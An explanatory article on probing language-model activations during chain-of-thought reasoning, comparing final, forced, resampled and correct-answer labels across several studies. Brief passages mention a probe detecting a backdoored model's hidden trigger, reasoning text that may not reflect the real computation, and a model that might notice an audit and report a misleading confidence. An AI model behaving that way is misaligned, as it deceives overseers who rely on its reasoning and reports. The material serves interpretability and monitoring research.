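# Interpreting Probe Test Loss as Evidence of Beliefs in Language Models

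## Probes, chains of thought and the loss a probe is scored by

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the internal activations of a larger neural network, which stays fixed throughout. In work on language models, that information is often the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The model writes out some reasoning before it picks an option, and the probe tries to predict that option from the activations along the way. A correct prediction well before the text commits to an answer suggests that the model already believed it. How strongly a probe's score supports that conclusion is hard to judge, and depends partly on whether the probe is trained to predict the answer at the end of the reasoning or the answer the model would have given at the moment the probe reads its activations.

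### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". In each layer, an attention step first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "Orleans" picks up information from "New", and the vector for "in" picks up information from all the words before it. A small feed-forward network (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana".

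Each step adds to the vector and leaves the old contents in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ, with some rescaling left out, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention step. The vector at layer 20 is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the first 20 layers wrote into it. An activation is one such vector: the numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. There are a great many of them. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed, has 32 layers and activations of 2,560 numbers each, so 200 tokens of text leave behind 6,400 activations, or about 16 million numbers.

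Information in the model moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so an activation doesn't depend on any later token. If a probe can predict, from the activation at the fortieth token, something the model will write at the two-hundredth, then the first forty tokens and the model's processing of them already held enough information to predict it.

To produce text, a program picks a token that the model rates as probable, appends it to the input and runs the model again. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes this way before its final answer, and it usually makes the answer more accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that, across 25 reasoning tasks, LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 46% accuracy when it had to answer at once and 69% when it first wrote a chain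 of thought, which took 197 tokens on average. Accuracy rose from 9% to 85% on school arithmetic problems but fell from 63% to 53% on film recommendations. The model may well have had its answers to the film questions available before it wrote any reasoning, but it can't have had the answers to most of the arithmetic problems, at least not in a form it could output at once.

### Training a probe

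Classifiers of this kind are older than today's language models. The first examples may be two studies from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, according to Belinkov's critical survey of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which dealt with image recognition and compared probes to thermometers at many points in a network. In one large network, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block measured, although training had rewarded only the network's final output. Between 2016 and 2019, many language researchers adopted the method and catalogued what they could read from activations, such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.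 Belinkov's survey also collects the doubts that followed, mainly that a good score may reflect the probe more than the model, and that the model may not use the property.

The procedure itself has hardly changed. A researcher runs the model over a set of questions, saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, and attaches a label to each one. The label is the probe's target, here one of the answer options. The simplest probe multiplies the activation h by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, which gives one score z per option. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

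p = softmax(Wh + b), where p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three options and 2,560 numbers per activation, such a probe has 7,683 adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them to raise the probability the probe assigns to the labels, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio point out that this fitting problem is convex, which means it has no local minimum worse than the global one. Two researchers with the same activations and labels should therefore reach the same training loss.

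A good fit on the training questions means very little, though. With 1,000 activations of 2,560 numbers each, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels, even coin flips. The score that matters is the one on held-out questions, which were not used to fit the probe.

All the tokens in a chain of thought lead to the same final answer, and neighbouring activations are very similar. If token 40 of a chain is in the training set and token 41 is in the test set, the probe can therefore score well just by recognising the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoid this by dividing the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four, so that no probe is tested on a chain it was trained on.

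A probe that receives a single activation may also miss information held at other tokens. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried single-token linear probes on long chains from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large open models trained to reason step by step, and found them near chance at predicting the final answer. An attention probe succeeded on the same task. It learns how much weight to give each token, pools the activations up to the chosen point using those weights, and predicts from the result. The failure of one kind of probe is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

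### Cross-entropy

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, and the same quantity serves as a score. For one question it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the label:

loss = −ln p(label)

If a question has three options, A, B and C, and the label is B, a probe that gives B a probability of 0.7 has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.357 nats (the nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). A probe that guesses uniformly gives B a probability of one third and has a loss of ln 3 = 1.099 nats. A probability of 1 on B gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3 nats. The split of the remaining probability between A and C doesn't affect the loss. The test loss is the average loss over the held-out questions, and lower is better.

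The right option here is the one given by the label. If the correct answer to the question is C and the model chose B, a probe for the model's answer should predict B.

Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy depends on how confident a probe is. Two probes could each rank the label first on 80% of a set of three-option questions and still have very different test losses. A probe that always gives its top-ranked option 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a test loss of 0.639. A probe that gives its top-ranked option 0.99 and the others 0.005 each has a test loss of 1.068, barely better than a uniform guess, because each miss has a loss of 5.3 nats. Many published results are nonetheless accuracies or ranking scores, which cannot be compared with a test loss in nats. Alain and Bengio mostly reported error rates, and Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted their probes by cross-entropy but reported how reliably they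 rank positive cases above negative ones.

### Why the final answer may be the wrong label

Most answer probes use the final answer as their target, which is convenient because the model writes it down. But this gives every activation in the chain of thought the same label. If a model's reasoning first favours A, reaches a contradiction and ends at C, its early activations are labelled C although nothing in them favoured C. A probe that correctly reads A from those activations then has a higher loss than if it had predicted C.

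Using final answers as labels can raise the loss substantially. Suppose the activations at some early point record perfectly which option the model is heading for, and that of the chains heading for B, 60% end at B and 40% at C. A probe trained on final answers can do no better on those chains than predict 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, which gives a loss of 0.673 nats. The loss on the same activations could in principle drop to zero if the labels were the midway answers.

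One way to get a midway label is to cut off the chain of thought and make the model answer at once, producing a forced answer. If models revise their answers as they reason, forced answers should fit the earlier activations better than final answers do, and probes trained on forced answers should reach a lower test loss. An early experiment on small models found this lower loss, but most of the signal turned out to be spurious.

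Some independent evidence suggests that revision happens. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations in the text occur almost exclusively in responses where their probe's prediction also shifts a lot. Within a response, the shift and the backtracking coincided less consistently. They trained the probes on final answers, so a shift is a change in the predicted final answer. This seems to be decent evidence that something changes during some chains of thought, but weaker evidence about what changes.

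The choice of label matters because people hope to catch faulty logic or bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, or having a second program read it, which works only if the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. Boppana and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. On easy recall questions they could predict the final answer from activations long before the text gave any sign of it, and they call such reasoning performative. The probe result alone could have another explanation. On an easy question nearly every line of reasoning leads to the same answer, so that answer is predictable whether or not the model has reached it yet. To judge whether the remaining text affected the answer, we need to know what the model would have answered without it. Boppana and colleagues did collect forced answers, which were also accurate early on the easy questions, but they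 used them as a separate measurement and kept the final answers as the probe's labels.

### Decodable, used, believed

An answer is decodable when a given probe predicts it from activations better than a baseline that uses only how often each label occurs. Test loss can show this directly, but it does not show what the probe relies on. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a probe for grammar may be tracking how common a word is. Han and colleagues warn of a more specific problem in chains of thought, where an activation may reveal only which option the model is about to name.

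For some purposes, such as raising an alarm, decodability is enough and we don't need to explain the mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. The probe scored above 99% at separating triggered from untriggered inputs, on a ranking measure where chance is 50%.

A model uses decoded information only if the information affects what the model goes on to write, and decoding the information does not show that it does. An activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The evidence is mixed, and Belinkov contrasts two studies. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) adjusted activations with the help of a grammar probe, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. Elazar and colleagues (2021) deleted properties that probes could read well, and the model's word prediction did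 not always suffer much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing should only generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means, such as changing the activations and watching the output.

Belief has further requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it with grammatical number, where use is simple to test. After an edit changes the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should favour "is" over "are" as the next word. No single output can test whether a system uses a belief, because what the system does with it depends on what else is going on in the system. For example, accurate beliefs would help both a truthful system and a deceptive one, but the two would write opposite things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore count use as one requirement among several, including consistency across rephrasings of the same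 statement. They also allow that language models may contain nothing that meets these requirements, in which case they think talk of belief would probably not be very useful.

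## An experiment in which intermediate answers gave the lower loss

Baram Sosis reported the lower loss in 2025 in *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site. Sosis wanted to know whether language models start with a hunch and revise it as they work through a problem, as people often do, and found little sign of it. Only the probes trained on forced answers looked promising, but Sosis traced most of their signal to the models' tendency to pick certain letters.

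### Models and questions

Sosis ran the experiments in 2024 on compressed copies of five chat models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These older models were small even for their time, and they were not trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were.

The questions came from an elementary arithmetic task in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Sosis cut each question down to three options, tidied the formatting and put a few worked examples in front. One question asks for the result of adding 10 to 50, multiplying by 100 and dividing by 50, with the options (A) 110, (B) 120 and (C) 210. A typical chain of thought goes from 60 to 6,000 to 120 and ends with the answer, B.

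| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy when answering at once | Accuracy with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6% | 45.8% |
| 1.8 billion | 34.9% | 79.3% |
| 4 billion | 42.0% | 88.2% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| 14 billion | 49.3% | 81.2% |

A random guess is right a third of the time, so the two smallest models could do almost nothing without writing out the steps, and the largest got only half the questions right. (The 7 and 14 billion models fell behind the 4 billion one with a chain of thought because they often answered "none of the above" when their calculation matched no option. The smaller models just guessed.)

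### Two rough upper bounds and a lower bound

Sosis first had each model write a reference chain for every question at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. From the end of each sentence in that chain, the model then wrote ten new continuations at temperature 0.7, which allows less probable tokens. The share of continuations that reach the original answer shows how far the text up to that sentence determines the answer. If six of the ten end at B and four at C, even a perfect reading of the model at that sentence could predict a new continuation's answer only about 60% of the time. Sosis therefore treats resampling as an upper bound on how much information a model could have about its coming answer. The bound is rough because at temperature zero the text so far determines the rest of the chain, so a perfect reader could in principle predict the reference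 chain's answer with certainty.

Sosis also collected forced answers by cutting the reference chain after each sentence, adding the words "The answer is" and recording the probability of each letter. The first cut came before any reasoning, and the last left out the line that names the letter but kept the line that calculates the number. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had used nearly the same procedure in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to find out how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning.

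The forced answers give an upper bound because the interrupted model reads the same partial text that produced the original activations, and can then do extra work aimed directly at the answer. It should be able to work out again whatever it had worked out about its answer by that point. Sosis expected this bound to be tighter than the one from resampling, but was uneasy about it because suddenly demanding an answer puts the model in a very different state from the one it was in while reasoning. A forced answer measures what the model can infer from an unfinished text, which may not be what it was computing when it wrote that text. The forced answer could also understate what the model had worked out, and so fail as an upper bound, if the odd format kept the model from using information it had.

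For the third measurement, Sosis trained linear probes to predict the final answer from one activation at a time. The activations came from every token of the chain of thought, at the middle layer of each model, which had worked best in early trials. The nearest precedent was *Future Lens*, in which Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained linear models to predict the next token and the three after it from a single activation in the language model GPT-J. Sosis's prediction task was harder because the final answer can be many sentences away.

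A linear probe on one activation gives a lower bound on the information present, since it can miss information that is elsewhere in the model or that no linear readout can extract. Pal and colleagues, for example, recovered later tokens considerably more accurately by transplanting the activation into a second run of GPT-J with a specially trained prompt than by using linear models. However, this lower bound on information is not necessarily a lower bound on belief, because the probe will also pick up patterns in the labels that have nothing to do with the question.

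### What the three measurements found

The chains of thought were quite consistent. When the reference chain was right, almost all the continuations were right too, whichever sentence they started from. (The 0.5 billion model was an exception here and in most other respects.) When the reference chain was wrong, the larger models often reached the right answer if they restarted early, but continuations from later sentences usually kept the mistake. Even from the start, the continuations leaned towards the same wrong answer, though 10 to 20% picked the other wrong option even late in the chain.

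The forced answers were very different. Most models were confident and correct by the last cut, when the text usually contained the number and they only had to match it to a letter. But 60 to 80% of the way through a chain, they did barely better than at the start. So a model that would almost certainly reach 120 if it continued could not answer 120 when interrupted.

This agrees with what Lanham and colleagues found on algebra word problems with a much larger model (175 billion parameters). When its chain of thought was cut off before the last two sentences, the model seldom gave its original answer. On school science questions, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Sosis had picked a kind of task on which early answers are mostly guesses.

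For most of the chain, the probes for the final answer gave each option a probability close to one third. Near the end, the probability on the correct option rose to over 90% in two peaks. The first was where the model calculated the value of the answer, and the second was at the words "The answer is", just before the answer letter, which Sosis had removed. Sosis interprets this as the probe picking up the answer while the model writes it, and I see no reason in the data to infer anything more.

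Sosis found that training only on activations from the end of the chain made no noticeable difference, and that replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference. Probes trained to predict the numerical value of the answer largely failed.

To compare the measurements, Sosis calculated how far each set of probabilities X lay from a uniform guess over the n = 3 options, and how far it lay from certainty about the option the model finally chose:

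distance from a uniform guess = ln n − H(X), where H(X) = −Σ_k X_k ln X_k

distance from the final answer = −ln X(chosen)

The second distance is the cross-entropy loss with the final answer as the label. Suppose an interrupted model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and its chain of thought ends at B. Its distance from a uniform guess is 0.30 nats, and its distance from the final answer is 1.61 nats, which is worse than a uniform guess's 1.10. The forced answers were, on average, some way from uniform and also far from the final answer, so they were often wrong about where the chain would end. The probes stayed near uniform and were generally a little further from the final answer than the forced answers. Training probably explains part of the contrast, because cross-entropy trains a probe to spread its probability across the answers when it has little information, and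 an interrupted model has no such training.

### Probes trained on the forced answers

The final answer can be a poor label for early activations, so Sosis trained new probes on the same kind of activations to predict the forced answers.

These probes generally had a lower test loss than the probes for the final answer, and sometimes the difference was large. Early in the chain of thought, their outputs often split into two groups, which merged quite abruptly partway through. It looks as if the model starts with a firm expectation, which is right on some questions and wrong on others, and drops it when the reasoning reaches a certain point.

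The actual cause was that the models favoured certain letters, and the probes had learned this pattern. The favoured letter sometimes depended on how many sentences of reasoning the model had written before the interruption. In the example Sosis plotted, the stretch with two populations was the first sentence of the chain.

A made-up case shows how a letter preference can produce such a plot. Suppose a model interrupted in the first sentence answers C on 70% of questions, regardless of their content, but prefers no letter after the second sentence. A probe trained on these labels can give C a probability of 0.7 and the other letters 0.15 each just by detecting that an activation comes from the first sentence. If we plot the probability of the correct option, the questions whose correct option is C form a band at 0.7 and the rest form a band at 0.15. The gap between the bands disappears when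 the preference does, in the second sentence. None of this depends on the arithmetic. The preference also lowers the loss, because uneven labels are easier to predict.

Such a probe is correct in a narrow sense, because the model would answer C if interrupted at that point. But this shows only how the model answers when interrupted, not what it believes the answer is.

The preferences for particular letters could be extreme. When it had to answer at once, the 0.5 billion parameter model chose C on 74% of questions, B on the rest and never A. With a chain of thought, it chose A on 6%, B on 39% and C on 55%, and the models above 4 billion parameters had almost no preference. This complicates a comparison of the two targets, because the larger models' final answers mostly follow the arithmetic. The early forced answers come before the models have computed the answer, so a letter preference can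 affect them much more.

Sosis had randomised the order of the options in both the questions and the worked examples, and the preference remained. Experiments by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, suggest why. They tested 20 models to see whether they favoured a position in the list, such as the first, or the letter itself. Shuffling the letters so that B could stand beside any option changed the bias little, whereas removing the letters and having the model choose among the option texts usually reduced it a lot. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a broad exam benchmark varied with which letter was correct. The standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points normally, 4.5 with a chain of thought and 1.0 without letters. Randomising the order makes each letter correct equally often, but it can't stop a model from favouring the token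 C. The problem also appears in later models. *GYROval* (2026), a paper about testing the cultural values of language models, cites a preference for A across 43 models that persisted under random ordering.

To check the diagnosis, Sosis subsampled the data, discarding examples until the unwanted pattern was gone. For instance, if the forced answers at the first sentence were 30 As, 90 Bs and 180 Cs, one could keep 30 of each. The two populations mostly disappeared from the outputs of probes trained on the subsampled data, and these outputs looked much more like those of the original probes for the final answer. This is good evidence that letter preferences produced the odd shape.

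It is weaker evidence about the loss. Sosis published no table of losses, so we don't know how large the original advantage was or whether any of it survived the subsampling. The post also doesn't give a baseline loss for each target. Even a full table would need careful interpretation, because subsampling leaves less training data (90 of 300 examples in the case above), which can by itself raise a probe's test loss. A fair comparison would require retraining the final-answer probes on equally small sets.

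### How far the negative result reaches

Sosis called the experiments preliminary and offered two explanations for the missing beliefs: the models may have been too small, or the set-up may not have brought the beliefs out. A simpler explanation for arithmetic is that the models had no answer yet.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested this more thoroughly in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using nine models without reasoning training. Their problems were short chains of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, with no option letters for a model to favour. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every layer and token position, each on 10,000 examples, to predict the value of each variable. Before the chain of thought began, the best probes on Qwen2.5-7B predicted C, which takes one step to compute, with 51% accuracy, B with 23% and A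 with 18%. During the chain of thought, accuracy reached 100% for all three, typically a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. This supports Sosis's finding that the answer arrives late, and shows that linear probes can find intermediate results when they are present.

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a later post that builds on Sosis's work, used a larger model, Gemma-3 27B, and 500 harder exam questions with two options each. Linear probes stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260, and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The labels were the correct answers, split evenly between A and B, so a preference for one letter could not help the probe. But every activation in a chain still had the same label, and 500 independent questions are few when each activation has about 5,000 dimensions.

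A side experiment gives the strongest reason to doubt the probes. Sosis also tried CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions on which a chain of thought hardly improves accuracy. As expected, interrupted models guessed the final answer more consistently than on arithmetic, but the linear probes did even worse, and largely failed even at the end of the chain. Sosis suspected this was because these chains seldom state the answer as explicitly as a calculation does. Whatever the reason, the model could produce the answer from the text when the probe could not find it in a single middle-layer activation, so the probe's failure on arithmetic is weak evidence that the information was absent.

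Other work has found early answers with similar tools. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained linear probes on the last token before the chain of thought and concluded that instruction-tuned models have often settled on their answer by then. Boppana and colleagues used attention probes to read final answers early in reasoning models on easy questions. Sosis's negative result therefore applies to small, older models on sums they couldn't do without writing out the steps. It provides little evidence about whether a model revises an answer it already has, because testing this would require questions on which the model starts with one answer and ends with another.

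## Choosing what the probe should predict

One chain of thought can supply several labels for the same activation. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2 3B Instruct for the percentage profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 earns a 10% profit. The cost price is 25, so the correct answer is B, a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost price correctly, but then wrote that it would "calculate the loss" and answered D, a 3% loss.

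What a probe measures depends on the label it is trained to predict. Suppose it reads an activation from just before the word "loss". The label could be D, the model's final answer, or B, the correct answer. It could be the letter the model would give if interrupted at that point, or the confidence it would state. It could also be the distribution of answers the model reaches when restarted many times from that point, or a label marking its final answer as wrong.

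### Where the chain of thought will end

A probe that predicts the final answer early shows that the outcome was predictable at that point. The final answer is the right target for Cox and colleagues, who probe before the reasoning starts to find out whether the answer is already fixed. It is less suitable partway through a chain. In the book example, using it means labeling activations D even where the model could still have gone on to B.

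The label also depends on luck when a model samples its tokens, because a second run might end with a different answer. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who design test tasks for methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought, want labels that would come out roughly the same if another person regenerated the dataset from scratch. The final answer from a single run doesn't meet that standard when another run could end differently.

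Resampling replaces the single letter with a distribution over answers. Zur and colleagues used Forking Paths Analysis, a procedure from Bigelow and colleagues. At each token of a chain, it substitutes the alternatives the model rated most probable, has the model write several continuations from each, and weights the resulting answers by the tokens' probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "loss" a probability of 0.7 and "profit" 0.3. If 90% of continuations after "loss" and 10% of those after "profit" end at D, the label gives D a share of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. In the real example, the distribution shifted sharply from B to D at the single token "loss".

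This looks like a very different target from the final answer, but the two are closely related. If o is the distribution of answers from some point and a final answer is one random draw from it, then a probe that outputs p has an average loss of

H(o) + KL(o‖p), where KL(o‖p) = Σ_k o_k ln(o_k / p_k)

The first term is the entropy of o, which no probe can change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals o. The same prediction therefore minimises the expected loss for both targets. Resampling removes the noise of the single draw, but the probe is still trained to forecast the ending rather than to read what the model currently favours.

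*Forking Fast* (2026) reports that, with enough samples, these distributions stay almost constant over long stretches of a chain and change abruptly at a few forking points, sometimes after one token. With few samples, much of the movement is noise. The standard error of a share o estimated from S independent continuations is √(o(1 − o)/S), so when the true share is 0.6, the standard error is 0.15 with ten continuations and 0.05 with a hundred. Good labels therefore require many samples, and Zur and colleagues estimate that analysing one chain takes on the order of millions of tokens.

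They then tested whether a linear probe could predict the distribution from Llama's activation at the same token, which would take less compute. On ten questions from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the probe's KL loss at layer 8 was 0.11. Always predicting a uniform distribution gave a loss of 1.53, and always predicting the majority answer gave 0.85. They also ran the same text through another model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained probes on its activations to predict Llama's outcomes, which gave a loss of 0.19.

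The gap between 0.11 and the two baselines probably overstates how much the probe found in Llama's activations about its decision. Zur and colleagues held out token positions rather than whole questions, so a probe can do well by identifying where in the chain a token falls. A probe on Gemma's activations can do the same, so 0.19, the Gemma baseline, is the more informative comparison. Zur and colleagues take the remaining difference as a sign that Llama's activations carry information about its decision beyond what is in the text. That may be right, but Gemma-2 2B is a smaller model with shorter activation vectors, and it may summarise the text less well. Ten questions are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

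They also changed the activations while the model wrote, adding the average activation over 500 generations that ended at a chosen answer minus the average over 500 that ended elsewhere. In the book example, pushing the model towards B worked fairly often until the word "loss" and almost never afterwards. Across token positions, success correlated moderately (0.57, on logarithmic scales) with the share of ordinary continuations that ended at B. So the resampled distribution seems to track how open the outcome still is, at least in the one chain they plotted.

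*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a much longer chain, 67,117 characters by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. The paper estimates the chance of a correct answer from 16 continuations at each of 128 line breaks. In the first quarter of the chain, where the model repeatedly made and corrected errors in a calculation, this chance moved between 0.62 and 1. All ten points selected by changes in a probe's prediction were in that quarter. A method that instead looked for tokens the model was unsure of put six of its ten points later in the chain, where the chance stayed at 1 and the uncertainty was only about wording. This is a single example, but the selected changes in the probe's prediction occurred while the outcome was still uncertain.

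Resampling is most misleading on questions that a model solves reliably but slowly. In Sosis's arithmetic experiment, nearly all continuations of a correct chain reached the right answer, even from the first sentence. The resampled label would therefore give that answer a probability close to 1 before the model had done the calculation. A probe that matched the label would predict the model's eventual success, and might do some of the arithmetic itself to make that prediction.

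### What an interrupted model answers

Forcing the model to answer avoids this problem, because a model that hasn't finished the calculation usually can't give the result. It's better to record the probability of every answer letter than to record only the most likely letter. Otherwise a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets the same label, A, as a model that is certain of A.

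If a probe predicts forced answers well from the original activations, those activations already contain enough information to determine what the model would answer if made to answer immediately. Of the six targets, the forced answer comes closest to a midway belief, and the 2025 experiment obtained its lower loss with this target.

The main weakness is that the label comes from a separate run, in which the text is cut off and new words are added. The activations up to the cut are the same in both runs, so all the extra computation happens at the added words.

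If we cut off the calculation from the previous section after 60 × 100 = 6,000 and add "The answer is", the model might divide 6,000 by 50, match 120 to option B and answer B. But it may have done the division only because we interrupted it. In the original run, the activation at "6,000" might have contained no information about 120 and only helped the model start the next line. The forced answer would still label that activation B, even though the model had not yet computed that answer.

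A low test loss doesn't show what the probe is reading. It could be an answer the model has already worked out, the quantities the model would use to compute one after the phrase is appended (here 6,000 and the divisor 50), or a preference for a letter. Varying the appended phrase would help a little. If "The answer is" and "So I choose option" often produce different letters from the same partial text, the label depends more on the phrase than on the reasoning.

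The text can also inflate the confidence of a forced answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take images and text, and had them reason and answer repeatedly with all their earlier answers in the context. After one round, the probability of the answer rose to almost 1, but accuracy did not improve. According to the paper, ordinary chains of thought have a weaker form of this effect, even when the answer never appears word for word. On a set of questions about images, the more often the predicted answer appeared in the reasoning, the higher its probability tended to be, even when it was wrong. If forced answers grow more confident along a chain, the increase may therefore reflect repetition in the text rather than new evidence.

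Another option is to train the probe to predict the confidence the model would report if interrupted. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) cut off the model's chain of thought on logical problems and asked for its confidence in the final answer. They hoped that changes in confidence would separate the steps that influence the answer from reasoning made up to sound plausible. A probe that predicted these reports well would show that the activations before the interruption already determine the confidence the model would report.

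*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* warns that a model asked for its confidence might notice it is being audited and report a plausible figure whatever its internal state. Training a probe on those figures wouldn't solve this, because the probe would learn to predict the report, whether or not it is honest. The reports also vary little. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) inserted a request for a confidence rating into models' reasoning and found that they typically chose one of the two highest categories. On a scale from 0 to 99, they typically chose 98 or 99. A probe could predict most such labels to within one point without using any activations.

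The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) asks models for the probability that a partial chain of thought will lead to a correct answer, and tells them that small changes in reasoning should produce small changes in the score. Confidence could therefore rise smoothly partly because the models are following that instruction. A second prompt in the paper has the model output A if the reasoning will succeed and B if it won't, so a preference for one letter could distort that measure.

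### What is true

Labels for the correct answer come from the answer key, so they require no interruption or resampling. A probe that predicts the correct answer shows that the activations contain enough information to pick the right option, but not that the model will pick it. In *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, which used this target, Gemma-3 27B answered 86% of its two-option questions correctly. A probe that read the model's own answers perfectly would therefore score only 86% against the key. A probe that scored clearly higher would be more interesting, because it would be identifying correct answers that the model failed to give.

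A related target is whether an intermediate answer is correct. Models trained to reason at length often reach an answer and then try again, so a single chain of reasoning can provide many labeled examples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, collected chains from six open reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. They divided each chain into chunks, starting a new one at words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the answer key. The probe, a small neural network, used the last layer's activation at the end of each chunk to predict whether the answer was correct. A linear probe often performed as well.

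Zhang and colleagues report a ranking score, the chance that the probe rates a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. It passed 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on the harder AIME competition, though that test set had only 104 chunks. The probabilities were also mostly well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers that a probe rated at 0.8 were right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on school arithmetic but only 0.63 on the logic puzzles, which suggests that it had learned much more about correctness in mathematics than about correctness in general.

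Zhang and colleagues also placed probes earlier in each chunk, before the answer appeared. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. Always predicting "correct" would have scored about 77%, because 77% of this model's intermediate answers were correct. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, because their training loss gave extra weight to the rarer class, which reduced accuracy to some extent. Zhang and colleagues infer that the activations signal correctness in advance, but the accuracies alone are still weak evidence for this.

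A probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct could also score well by detecting only how easy the question is, since models answer easy questions correctly more often. One could test for this by checking whether the probe rates right intermediate answers higher than wrong ones in the same chain.

The paper's most practical result doesn't show whether the probe measures anything beyond the difficulty of the question. When a program stopped the model as soon as the probe scored an intermediate answer above 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy hardly changed (88.2% against 88.6%). Stopping after a fixed number of chunks gave about 82.5% accuracy for a similar number of tokens. But a probe that measured only difficulty could also beat a fixed limit, because it would stop the model early on easy questions and let it continue on hard ones.

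Zhang and colleagues found much weaker signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model without training in long reasoning, and suggest that such training strengthens them. Part of the difference could come from the amount of data, since Llama supplied one example per problem and the reasoning model about six. Chen, Hu and Hong apply a similar idea to single reasoning steps, training a predictor of whether each step is true and using it to choose between possible paths. Neither kind of probe identifies which option a model favours, so the predicted chance of being right could stay at 0.8 while the model moves from B to C.

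### Two cases with a known state

In two well-known experiments on small networks, choosing the right target revealed how the network represented information. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on sequences from a hidden Markov process. This process moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state, and the network receives only the tokens.

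To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer has to keep a probability for each hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose two states start out equally likely, and the first emits "a" 80% of the time and the second 20%. After an "a", the probability of the first state is 0.8. If the process stays in its current state 90% of the time, the probability that it will be in the first state at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Since the researchers designed the process, they could calculate the correct belief exactly after every token.

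They used these beliefs as the target for a linear probe. One of their processes had three hidden states, so each belief was a point in a triangle, and the theory predicted that the points would form a fractal. The probe recovered that fractal from the activations. In another process, some different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction, and the activations, taken across several layers, still distinguished them. These results are much stronger evidence than a good score on an answer label, because the target was a changing belief with a known value at each token, and it contained information that the next-token prediction alone did not.

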